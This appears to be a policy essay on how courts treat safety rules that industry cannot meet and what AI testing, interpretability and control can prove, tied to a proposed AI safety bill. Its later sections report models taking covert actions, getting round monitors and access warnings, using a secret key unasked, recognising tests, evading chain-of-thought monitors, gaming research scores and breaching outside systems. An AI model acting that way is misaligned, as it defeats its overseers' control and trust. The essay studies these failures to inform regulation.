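Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft AI safety bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the largest developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans, report major incidents and submit to regular outside reviews. The government could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that a disaster was foreseeable and close. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape, and the disaster would have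 to be on the scale that the FRONTIER Act covers, with over 50 deaths or serious injuries or damage above $1 billion. This seems narrower than the power Amodei had described, which would let the government act when safeguards failed to keep up with capabilities.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz attacked the draft in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* for overriding important state laws while offering little enforcement in return. He quotes Charlie Bullock, who found the bill reasonable and better than the FRONTIER Act on auditors' access to information, but weaker on emergency shutdowns and on the government's power to write rules. Bullock also pointed out that someone who did not trust the president to use emergency powers fairly might want to limit them. That is a serious reason to involve a judge, but not to make the judge wait until the danger is near.

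### When the whole industry falls short

The main criticism of qualified duties is that companies can all comply with them and still all be unsafe. If "state of the art" means whatever the leading developers do, each of them complies by doing what the others do, however dangerous that is. A company that invented a better safeguard might even regret it, because the law would then hold it and its competitors to a higher standard.

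American courts dealt with a similar argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Other tugs had taken shelter after receiving radio forecasts of the storm, but these two had no working radios. Their owner could argue that it had followed industry custom, since only one tug company on the coast supplied its boats with radios.

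Learned Hand, writing for the appeals court, held the tugs' owner liable. He accepted that common practice is usually a good guide to reasonable care, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Courts, not the industry, ultimately decide what care requires. A radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and it would have kept the tugs in port.

Supporters of qualified duties can therefore reply that the criticism applies to only one reading of one phrase. In the earlier example, a court could find an AI developer negligent for leaving out the second monitor, even if most of its competitors did the same, if the court thought the benefit worth the cost. Legislators can make this explicit by defining "state of the art" as the EU's code does. The FRONTIER Act also partly addresses the problem by requiring the government to revoke a verifier's licence when new technology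 makes the verifier's methods obsolete.

The reply works when a precaution exists, and Hand could point to a radio that the tugs' owner could have bought. If nobody has invented a way to keep a model from switching off its monitor, no court can blame a developer for not installing one. The only precaution left is not to release the model. Negligence law can treat a decision to go ahead as careless, but courts usually ask how carefully someone carried out an activity, and seldom whether they should have done less of it or none at all. In 1980 the American legal economist Steven Shavell identified this as a weakness of negligence compared with strict liability, which gives a company a reason to do less of something dangerous.

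Regulators can deal with this gap by setting a limit that applies no matter how much the developer has done. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for example, generally treats an industrial risk as unacceptable if it gives a member of the public more than a one-in-10,000 chance of dying each year. Below that limit, the company must still reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. A similar limit for AI would be an outcome standard, which an agency could apply only if it could measure the risk.

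Another difficulty is that courts usually apply these duties after the harm is done. The T.J. Hooper's owner learned only four years after the barges sank that it should have bought a radio. A court can still compensate the owners of lost coal after that long, but a judgment that a developer should have been more careful would do little for the victims of a catastrophe, and the developer might not have the money to pay them. Qualified duties protect people from catastrophes only if someone applies them before release, which requires a regulator or verifier who knows what the best safeguards are. Much of that knowledge is currently inside the companies. The disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois may help, because officials can compare a developer's published safety plan with what other developers say they can do.

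## How courts have treated rules that industry could not meet

Companies have often asked judges to throw out a strict rule because nobody in their industry could meet it. They have usually lost when the legislature clearly chose the rule. They have done better against government agencies, which have only the powers a statute gives them and must explain how they use those powers. The main cases concern machinery, cars and factory air, but AI developers now make the same complaint.

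### The grindstone that no factory could lawfully use

Section 14(1) of Britain's Factories Act 1937 required every factory to fence the dangerous parts of its machines securely, unless their position or construction made them just as safe. Mr Frost, a fitter at a steelworks, was grinding a piece of metal when his thumb touched the revolving stone. A hood covered much of the stone but left a gap, which was necessary for grinding.

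Frost sued his employer over his injury, and the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided the case in *John Summers & Sons Ld. v. Frost* (1955). The employer argued that Parliament could not have meant to require a fence that made the machine unusable. The judges rejected this argument because Section 14 had no exception for such machines, although other sections of the same Act used the words "reasonably practicable". If a factory could not both fence a grindstone and use it, the Act in effect banned the grindstone. According to LawTeacher's *John Summers & Sons Ltd v Frost*, the court did not find Frost partly to blame for his injury.

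The duty was absolute, but it applied only to dangerous parts. In *John Summers and Sons Ltd v Frost* the judges used a test from 1897, under which a part is dangerous if people can reasonably anticipate danger from it in the ordinary course of events. Parliament could likewise impose an absolute duty to contain any AI model that a sensible developer would expect to be dangerous.

Factories kept grinding metal after the ruling, and for the next fifteen years a factory with a working grindstone was normally in breach and had to compensate anyone it injured. Fuller would have disliked so many tolerated breaches, but injured workers were better off than they would have been under a qualified duty. The law allowed ministers to adjust its requirements, and their 1970 regulations let factories leave the working part of the wheel exposed if they fitted suitable guards. Since the 1990s British regulations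 have required guards on dangerous parts only as far as is practicable.

British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament on the grounds that people cannot obey it. An absolute duty to keep AI models under control would therefore bind developers in Britain, as long as Parliament stated it clearly.

### The option of shutting down

The 1970 amendments to the US Clean Air Act required each state to write a plan that would, within three years of its approval, reduce pollutants such as sulphur dioxide to a level that protected health. Union Electric, which ran three coal-fired power stations around St. Louis, missed the 30-day period for challenging Missouri's plan and obtained one-year exemptions instead. In 1974 the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told the company that its stations were violating the plan.

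Union Electric then went to court. It claimed that low-sulphur coal had become too scarce and expensive, that nobody had invented reliable equipment for removing sulphur dioxide, and that the unreliable equipment on sale would cost more than $500 million.

In *Union Electric Co. v. EPA* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that neither the EPA nor a court could reject a state's air pollution plan because it was infeasible. The Clean Air Act required the EPA to approve any plan that met eight criteria, and feasibility was not one of them. The Senate had also insisted on a fixed deadline when the House of Representatives wanted only a "reasonable time". A state could therefore try to force industry to develop new technology, and accept the loss of an industry if the attempt failed. In a footnote, the Court remarked that no plan is literally infeasible, because polluters "always have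 the option of shutting down". Supporters of a ban on superintelligence make the same argument about AI developers.

The company could still raise infeasibility elsewhere. It could ask Missouri for another exemption, and any EPA order to comply had to allow a reasonable time and consider the company's good-faith efforts. The Court expressly left open whether a company could plead infeasibility when the government tried to penalise it, and whether the Constitution guarantees a chance to make that argument at some point. So the case is strong authority that an infeasible rule can be valid, but it does not settle whether the government may punish a company that could not comply.

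Justice Lewis Powell agreed with the result but found it alarming. If the company was right, it would have to cut off a large city's electricity, which might damage public health more than the pollution did. He supposed the government would find some way to keep the power on, but thought Congress would have struck a different balance if it had foreseen the problem. His concern would apply to AI if hospitals or power grids came to depend on a model that its developer had to withdraw.

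### Who has to prove that the technology is missing

The 1970 amendments also required cars from the 1975 model year to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons than the 1970 limits allowed. Congress let the EPA give manufacturers one more year if, among other conditions, they established that the necessary technology was not available. Several companies applied for the extension, and the EPA refused in May 1972.

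The EPA had data from 500 test cars. Only one had met the limits, and none had been driven 50,000 miles, the distance over which a car had to keep meeting them. After adjusting the test results for factors such as lead in petrol and the ageing of catalytic converters, the EPA predicted that the companies could still comply.

In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected the EPA's predictions of car emissions. The EPA had calculated that emissions from Ford's cars would fall as the cars aged from 4,000 to 50,000 miles, whereas the National Academy of Sciences had assumed that emissions would multiply by 2.5. For General Motors, the EPA had combined readings from the company's engines with data on converters fitted mainly to Fords, so it was predicting the performance of a car that nobody had tested.

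The court divided the burden of proof. The companies had the test data, so they had to produce it first, which they did. The EPA then had to show that its prediction method was reliable, because it had devised the method. But the judges rejected the companies' claim that technology was "available" only if it already existed when they applied. The EPA could count on improvements during the two years before production if it gave good reasons to expect them.

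The judges also compared the two mistakes the EPA could make. Wrongly granting a delay would do little environmental harm, since 1974 cars already had to emit 80% less hydrocarbon than cars without controls. Wrongly refusing one could eliminate many jobs. It could also punish Ford, which seemed to be ahead of its competitors, if the government relaxed the limits at the last minute to rescue them. The judges did not believe the government would actually shut down the car industry, on which about one in seven American jobs depended.

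The same comparison could favour the agency when the case concerns a frontier model, because the agency can end a mistaken delay but can't undo a catastrophe. A court that followed this reasoning might accept weaker evidence from an agency that refused permission than from one that granted it. The agency would still have to persuade the court that a catastrophe was a serious possibility.

Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed that the EPA should reconsider, but he did not think judges knew enough to assess its statistics. He would have required the agency to let its critics question its methods before it decided. AI cases would raise the same difficulty, probably in a worse form, because AI experts disagree about more than engineers did about catalytic converters. The EPA's *Decision of the Administrator* (1973), issued in April, gave the companies their extra year but set interim limits.

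### A safety standard without a reliable test

In 1971 American regulators ordered car makers to protect people in crashes without relying on them to fasten a seat belt. The final deadline was August 1975, and manufacturers expected to need airbags to comply. The statute required safety standards to be "practicable" and "stated in objective terms". The manufacturers argued that regulators could require only devices that were ready to install.

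In *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the argument that regulators could require only existing devices. It reasoned that under such a limit, regulators could never require an improvement that manufacturers had not already chosen to develop, and that Congress had passed the statute to end that situation. But the court added that it was not suggesting that regulators could make a manufacturer "perform the impossible" or put one out of business.

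The manufacturers won on a different point. Regulators would check compliance by crashing cars with dummies inside, but the specifications allowed a dummy's neck to be anything from very stiff to very flexible, and left too much freedom in the construction of the head and chest. Two dummies could both meet the specifications and record very different forces in identical crashes, so a car might pass the manufacturer's test and fail the government's. The regulators promised not to blame manufacturers for differences between dummies. The court found this inadequate because officials would still have to judge what had caused each difference in results.

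The judges held that regulators could require manufacturers to invent a safety device, but not the test for it. They postponed the requirement until a reasonable time after regulators had specified a better test dummy. Judge William Miller dissented in part. He thought the word "objective" applied to the permitted level of injury, not to the test equipment, and that regulators could require the industry to help develop the test. He feared the ruling would indefinitely delay a device that could save many lives.

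This decision is probably the most useful precedent for AI developers. An agency that limited the risk of escape to one in a million would be setting them a target that nobody can measure. However, the ruling depended on the phrase "objective terms", which Congress could leave out of an AI statute.

The court also told regulators to reconsider how the standard applied to convertibles, because soft-top cars could not pass the rollover test and Congress had not intended to abolish them. Developers who publish their models' weights could make a similar argument against a rule that every model must have a working off switch, but they would need evidence that Congress wanted open models to remain available.

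### What "feasible" means in a workplace

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires the Secretary of Labor to protect workers from toxic substances "to the extent feasible". An early dispute over this phrase concerned vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastic. By 1974 thirteen workers exposed to it had died, many from a very rare liver cancer. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the permitted level from 500 parts per million to 50 in an emergency order, and then to 1. Manufacturers cited a consultants' report that engineering could reduce levels to 2 to 5 parts per million in plants that made the gas, but only to 10 to 15 in plants that turned it into plastic resin.

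In *Society of the Plastics Industry, Inc. v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (1975), the Second Circuit upheld OSHA's vinyl chloride limit. OSHA had conceded that some jobs would not meet the limit soon, but expected most to do so in time. The court noted that manufacturers had also predicted they could not meet the emergency limit, then improved quickly. It had little sympathy for the industry, citing its "continued procrastination" in protecting workers. ELR's *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld*, a commentary from the time, observed that the judges dealt "almost cursorily" with whether the industry could comply.

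The rule allowed the gas to exceed one part per million where engineering could not reach that limit, provided the employer reduced it to the lowest practicable level and supplied breathing equipment. An AI rule could similarly require isolated computers and human approval for any model that did not meet the main standard.

In *United Steelworkers of America v. Marshall* (1980), a later case about lead, the D.C. Circuit gave "feasible" a more exact meaning. OSHA had reduced the limit for lead in workplace air from 200 to 50 micrograms per cubic metre. Employers could rely partly on respirators at first, but had one to ten years, depending on the industry, to meet the limit by changing their equipment and working methods. The court required OSHA to show a reasonable possibility that a typical firm in each industry could develop and install controls to meet the limit in most of its operations.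 It upheld most of the rule, but told OSHA to reconsider whether several industries could comply. An employer with an unusually difficult process could still try to prove infeasibility if OSHA took action against it.

This test requires evidence that a solution is likely, but the solution need not be proven. OSHA could study ventilation systems and estimate how far a factory might improve them. To require control of frontier models, an agency would have to predict a scientific discovery, and it might not find enough evidence to satisfy a court.

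The Supreme Court set another condition in a 1980 case about benzene. *Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a 1983 law review article, quotes the leading opinion, which required OSHA to find a "significant risk" before issuing a permanent standard but did not demand scientific certainty. The article also explains that in 1981 the Court decided OSHA need not weigh costs against benefits, because Congress had told it to consider what was feasible instead. An AI agency with a similar statute could issue a rule whose costs modestly exceeded its benefits, but it would need more than a theoretical possibility of a model escaping.

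### Europe's limits on strict rules

European Union law has a general principle of proportionality, which requires a measure to suit its purpose and go no further than necessary. In technical fields, however, the EU's Court of Justice normally overturns legislation only if it is manifestly inappropriate.

In *Afton Chemical* (2010), the EU Court of Justice upheld a directive's limit on a manganese additive in petrol, set while the European Commission developed a method for assessing the additive's dangers. The manufacturer argued that the science did not justify the limit. The Court reasoned that legislators may take precautions when the evidence is uncertain but real harm to health is likely if the danger exists. An AI developer could therefore have difficulty overturning an EU restriction just because researchers had not finished developing the tests. However, fuel companies could comply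 by leaving out the additive, so the case gives more support to a ban on release than to an outcome standard for models already in use.

The EU principle of legal certainty requires rules to be clear enough for people to know their obligations. A duty to prevent "loss of control" might breach this principle if the law did not define the phrase, especially if violations carried large fines.

European judges do not always read strict wording as imposing an absolute duty. A 1989 EU directive requires employers to "ensure" workers' safety in every aspect of their work. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act requires this only so far as is reasonably practicable, and the European Commission sued Britain, arguing that this weakened the directive. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (2007), the European Court of Justice dismissed the case. It held that the directive did not make employers liable for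 every accident regardless of fault, and that the Commission had not proved that the British law fell short. Because "ensure" may not be enough to create an absolute duty, a legislature that wants one for AI should say so explicitly.

EU regulators have been less willing to excuse AI companies. EU law requires personal data to be accurate, but a language model can invent facts about real people. Data protection authorities formed a taskforce on ChatGPT in April 2023, soon after Italy temporarily restricted the service. In May 2024, the European Data Protection Board published the taskforce's report, which gave preliminary views and was not binding. The taskforce thought companies could not use technical impossibility to justify breaking data protection law, partly because they must plan for compliance when they choose how to process data. It recommended warning users that ChatGPT's answers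 might be false, but did not think warnings alone would satisfy the duty of accuracy.

Courts have since disagreed about who should bear the consequences of false output. In May 2025 a court in the US state of Georgia ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked a radio host to embezzlement, partly because the judge found that OpenAI had not been negligent. It had tried to reduce such errors and had warned users about them. In September 2025 a court in Hamburg issued a preliminary injunction against xAI after its chatbot Grok falsely claimed that a campaign group received public money. xAI had to stop the claim even though nobody can make a chatbot completely accurate. The outcomes differed largely because the German court could order a company to stop a false statement without finding it careless, whereas the American claim required fault.

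### What a clear statute cannot settle

The outcome of the American cases depended largely on whether Congress had made feasibility a condition. Opponents can still challenge a strict rule in several ways.

One ground for challenging such rules is vagueness. The Constitution requires laws to give fair notice of what they forbid, and courts apply this requirement more strictly to crimes than to civil rules for businesses. In the Sanders–Casar bill, the computing limit would probably survive a vagueness challenge, but the definition of superintelligence is more vulnerable, particularly since offenders could go to prison. A numerical limit on risk is precise, but a developer may not be able to determine from it whether its model is lawful. Courts have not settled whether that violates the notice requirement.

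Criminal law offers individuals some further protection. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president after inspectors found rats in a company warehouse. But it also said that the criminal part of the food-safety law "does not require that which is objectively impossible", and that an executive could argue he had been powerless to prevent the violation. The Court was interpreting only one statute, and an AI executive who could have cancelled a release would struggle to make that argument.

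Agencies also have to avoid *arbitrary action*, which means deciding without good reasons or ignoring important evidence. This requirement protects the public as well as companies. In 1983 the Supreme Court overturned the government's decision to drop its rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts, because regulators had not properly explained the decision.

A court's decision can also depend on who has to obey the rule. Congress had told refiners to use fuel made from plant waste, which producers were struggling to make in any quantity. The EPA set an optimistic target for 2012, partly to encourage production, but the appeals court in Washington rejected it in *American Petroleum Institute v. EPA* (2013). Car makers could at least try to invent cleaner cars, but refiners had little control over whether other companies produced the fuel. A rule that fined hospitals because developers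 had not solved alignment would be open to the same objection.

The *major questions doctrine* may be the largest obstacle for an American agency. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great economic and political significance. The EPA had tried to use a general provision on power stations to shift electricity generation away from coal. A general power to make software safe would probably not let an agency halt the development of frontier AI. The doctrine does not limit what Congress may enact. In 2024 the Court also stopped requiring judges to defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. Judges had deferred to the EPA in this way in the 1970s.

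### One AI rule made in two ways

Congress could forbid developers to keep a frontier model in use unless its chance of escaping human control is below one in a million each year. The statute could define escape and rule out technical infeasibility as an excuse. Alternatively, Congress could tell an agency to set "practicable" AI safety standards "in objective terms", and the agency could adopt the same rule.

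| Developer's objection | If Congress made the rule | If the agency made the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can build a model that complies. | Weak, because the developer can withdraw its model. | Strong, unless the agency shows that compliance is likely by the deadline. |
| Nobody can measure the risk. | Uncertain, though it would make a breach hard to prove. | Very strong, because the standard is not in objective terms. |
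| The decision is too important for an agency. | Does not apply. | Strong, if the rule would stop most frontier development. |
| The evidence does not justify the rule. | Weak, because courts demand little evidence for economic legislation. | Depends on the agency's evidence and reasons. |

The statute would probably be valid, but the government might never win a case under it. The government would normally have to prove a breach, and it cannot measure the risk either. A conditional prohibition would avoid this problem.

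The agency could improve its chances by setting a future deadline, publishing a test that gives consistent results, and accepting the lowest achievable risk where a developer could not meet the limit. These changes would make its rule much more like the one for vinyl chloride, but the rule would no longer guarantee the original level of safety. The agency also could not publish such a test until someone invented one.

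To let an agency keep models off the market in the meantime, Congress would have to grant that power explicitly and put the burden of proof on the developer. A developer that was refused permission could still go to court, but the agency could defend its refusal by explaining what evidence was missing, even if nobody yet knew how to produce it.

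## What current alignment, interpretability and testing can establish

An agency that licensed frontier models would have to judge the evidence developers could give it. By late 2026, developers could measure many kinds of bad behaviour in their models and train much of it away. But none could show that a widely used model's chance of escaping control was below one in a million each year, and better training alone would not enable them to show it.

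### How far training reduces bad behaviour

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, tried to train models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. They trained the models to reason about written principles against such behaviour before acting. In tests that differed from the training, the share of runs in which OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions fell from about 13% to about 0.4%. The lower rate is still about 4,000 times higher than one in a million.

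OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports further progress. It compares Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026 as its most capable model, with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Behaviour in the test | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a refusal by a monitoring program | 5% | None seen |
| Looked for a way round an access warning | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits system planted as bait | 55.4% | None seen |
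| Caused an unintended outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Drew a serious flag in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The coding figures come from the largest test. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to AI coding agents and made each model produce the next step, using simulated tools. An AI monitor flagged actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. It raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. In one case, Astra found and used a secret key without asking the user.

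If Astra drew serious flags at the same rate across ten million tasks a day, it would draw about 6,300 daily. The real number could be very different, because the monitor can make mistakes and the public's tasks differ from those of OpenAI's staff. None of the flags was for a catastrophe. But under an absolute legal duty never to exceed a user's authority, every breach would count, so a developer that had halved its failures could still break the law thousands of times a day.

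Failure rates also depend heavily on instructions. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra very hard hacking challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, but in only 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. A statute that set a maximum failure rate would therefore have to specify the test conditions.

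In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could speed up this work. They chose ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards). For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, applied it to a small model for about half an hour and received a score on several public tests. The agents could not see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected methods that significantly damaged the small model's other abilities.

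The agents' best methods reduced all ten failures and also worked on a test the agents had never optimised for. These methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers, although each researcher had at most eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing its results. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, which then scored 65% on a simulated audit of its behaviour. The version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training scored 72%.

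Much of the bad behaviour remained. In comparisons on sycophancy, the full team of agents closed only 23% to 29% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance, though Chen and colleagues excluded these attempts from their results. More importantly for a law on catastrophes, the agents could work only on failures that already had a test.

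### What a run of clean tests proves

Suppose a model fails in a fraction *p* of its uses, and a tester runs *n* independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the tester sees none, she can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below the value of *p* at which that chance is 5%. That value is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

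If a model completes 10,000 test runs without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. For a model used ten million times a day, that could mean up to 3,000 failures a day. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the tester would need about three million runs without a failure.

In Apollo's tests of Astra, which OpenAI also reports, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, it falsified data in none of 20,000 runs, though the true rate with that prompt could still be as high as 1.5 in 10,000.

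Three million runs is only about 55 times the number of coding tasks that OpenAI simulated, so a large developer could probably do that many. But a legal limit on escape might apply to a whole year of use. At ten million uses a day, or 3.65 billion a year, each use would need less than about a 3-in-10-quadrillion chance of escape to keep the yearly risk below one in a million, assuming every use carried the same risk. Showing this would take about 11 quadrillion clean runs, or three million years of testing at ten million runs a day. A developer could shorten the test by proving that most uses cannot lead to an escape, for example because the model has no tools in those uses, but most of the evidence for safety would then come from the proof rather than the test.

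Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion about life-critical software in 1993. An aircraft's flight-control system might need to fail less than once per billion hours. By the same calculation, to show this, engineers would have to run one copy without failure for three billion hours, or more than 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli also considered having separate teams write several versions of a program, so that the working versions could outvote one that failed. This works well only if the versions fail independently, and they found that proving independence would take an equally impractical amount of testing.

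Aviation regulators examine how a company specifies, writes and checks its software, rather than demanding a measured failure rate. Engineers can trace each safety requirement to particular lines of code. A frontier model has no lines of code that correspond to "do not escape", so an AI regulator could require the same documents without getting the same assurance.

### When a model recognises the test

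The 3/*n* calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use, which may not be true if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In 41.1% of Apollo's runs at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest, Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, partly for this reason and partly because it had only three days for testing. The 2025 study with OpenAI had already found that models took fewer covert actions because they thought they were being tested.

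Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises half of 10,000 trials. Only the other 5,000 provide evidence about its behaviour in real use, so the upper limit on its failure rate doubles to 6 in 10,000. If it recognises every trial, the results provide no such evidence, and running a million more trials would not help. A tester can't easily tell how many trials the model recognised. The technology publication Transformer points out that Astra writes out less of its reasoning than earlier models did, so it may recognise tests more often than the figures indicate.

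OpenAI has some good evidence in reply. Its simulated coding tasks were fairly realistic. An AI judge asked to pick the real record from a pair chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, when random guessing would give 50%. Astra's reasoning mentioned evaluation in only 9.6% of these tasks. When OpenAI excluded every task in which it found signs that either model suspected a test, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is convincing evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol in ordinary coding work. It provides much less information about catastrophes, because employees' past tasks contain few opportunities to cause one, and a simulated opportunity is hard to make believable.

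Recognising a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In the UK institute's hacking challenges, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated. If it attacked outside targets only when it had correctly worked out that they were fake, the results exaggerate the danger. The institute had not yet established whether it did. A test that the model may recognise is even harder to call objective than the crash tests in *Chrysler*.

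### What researchers can read from a model

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. Monitors can scan this text for signs of deception, which is currently the easiest way to find out why a model did something. The method became less reliable in 2026. OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought was less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information, and that Astra could complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. They found no sign that it could hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so the problem may be limited to simpler misbehaviour for now. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that such monitoring had "no good substitute now", according to Transformer.

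Interpretability could provide a substitute, and OpenAI already uses it for monitoring. Help Net Security describes classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a short piece of text) and refer anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

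Researchers can sometimes trace the steps a model takes to reach an answer. In 2025 Anthropic researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found that internal features representing Texas became active on the way to the answer, Austin. But they said their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

In another Anthropic experiment that year, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal activity and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only chat with the model, failed. This is encouraging, although the teams knew there was something to find, and the successful ones could search the data that had created it.

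Finding a hidden objective is easier than showing that a model has none. A classifier that catches 95% of the deceptive reasoning researchers have planted may still miss most of the deception that arises in other ways. To rule out dangerous reasoning, researchers would need to know every form it could take or read the model completely. Stanovsky and colleagues describe one attempted shortcut, compressing a large model into a smaller one that is easier to study. The smaller model usually performs worse and is still too complicated to interpret usefully.

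### Which safety arguments are available

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sorted the arguments a developer could use in a safety case into four types. They expected developers to rely on these roughly in the order below as models became more powerful.

| Argument | What the developer claims | Main difficulty in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not cause a catastrophe even without restrictions. | OpenAI rates Astra's hacking ability as Critical, the top level in its own risk framework. |
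| Control | Safeguards would stop the model even if it tried. | Written reasoning reveals less, and confinement has failed. |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause a catastrophe but reliably will not. | Tests may not represent real use. |
| Deference | AI advisers at least as credible as human experts judge the model safe. | The developer must first show that the advisers are trustworthy. |

A developer can still argue inability for weaker models and for some kinds of harm, but for the most capable models it has to rely much more on control. In 2024 Clymer and colleagues rated monitoring among the most promising arguments, along with "externalized reasoning", the argument that a model cannot do anything very dangerous without first writing out its thinking. Astra has weakened the externalized reasoning argument. Clymer and colleagues also judged that it would probably take fundamental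 research advances to show that a capable model is not just waiting for a good opportunity to misbehave, and nothing published since has clearly supplied those advances.

OpenAI now wants developers to document safety before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. But OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls full safety cases an aspiration and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

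A developer can combine several arguments for a model's safety, but the combination may be weaker than it looks. Suppose three checks each miss one dangerous model in ten. If they fail independently, one dangerous model in 1,000 gets past all three. If they all miss the same models, for example because those models recognise tests, one in ten does. A safety case that wrongly assumed independence would understate the risk a hundredfold, even if its figures for each check were correct.

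In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute expect this problem to get worse as AI agents do more of the research. Agents with the same training are likely to share blind spots. Developers also train them to produce work that people approve of, so the remaining mistakes tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues are therefore less hopeful than Chen and colleagues, but the two papers are compatible. The agents that Chen and colleagues studied did well when a test could score their work, but no test can score a judgement about what all the results together imply for a catastrophe that has never happened.

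### What the incidents of 2026 add

OpenAI believed it had isolated the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Both companies specialise in AI safety more than most, yet both were wrong about whether their models were confined. Control arguments depend on this kind of belief, so a few real failures should count for more than thousands of runs without a failure in a simulation that assumes the confinement works.

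OpenAI then wrote the test with the planted bait to see whether a model would do something similar. Astra never attacked the bait, although OpenAI says this does not show that the model would respect every limit on its authority in real use. The test is useful, but its designers knew what to look for only because of the earlier incident.

Later in the year, OpenAI's internal tests did find that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, and the company shelved the model's planned October release (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). This suggests that good results for one version of a model may not carry over to the next, so a regulator that approved Astra would have needed fresh evidence for its successor. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, shows that the company does not rely on alignment alone.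 It describes isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model, and further safeguards after release.

These cases also show that evidence of danger is much easier to get than evidence of safety, since one serious failure can justify keeping a model off the market, but many passed tests may not justify releasing it. An agency with the power to stop a model could therefore often use it well with current methods, even without a sound basis for certifying any model as safe.

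### Whether guarantees are impossible in principle

Some researchers argue that safety guarantees are mathematically impossible for advanced AI. If they are right, setting a deadline for providing such guarantees would be pointless. How far their results apply to a law depends on the assumptions behind them.

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, a preprint, makes four main assumptions:

1. The model is flexible enough to fit any pattern in a large set of examples.
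2. A safe model must avoid catastrophe on every possible input.
3. A higher rate of error never makes a catastrophe less likely.
4. Society tolerates less risk as models become more powerful, so the permitted error shrinks towards zero.

Yao concludes that safe models have "measure zero", which means that a model picked at random would almost certainly be unsafe. Yao also concludes that checking safety is "coNP-complete", so no known method can do it quickly in every case.

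A law that allowed a one-in-a-million chance of escape would not satisfy the second assumption, because it would tolerate dangerous inputs if they were rare enough. Yao claims that the results extend to small, non-zero errors, but uses the same symbol for both the share of inputs on which a model acts unsafely and the size of small changes to an input. The definition based on small changes still requires safety on every input, so a result about it would not rule out a standard that permits rare failures.

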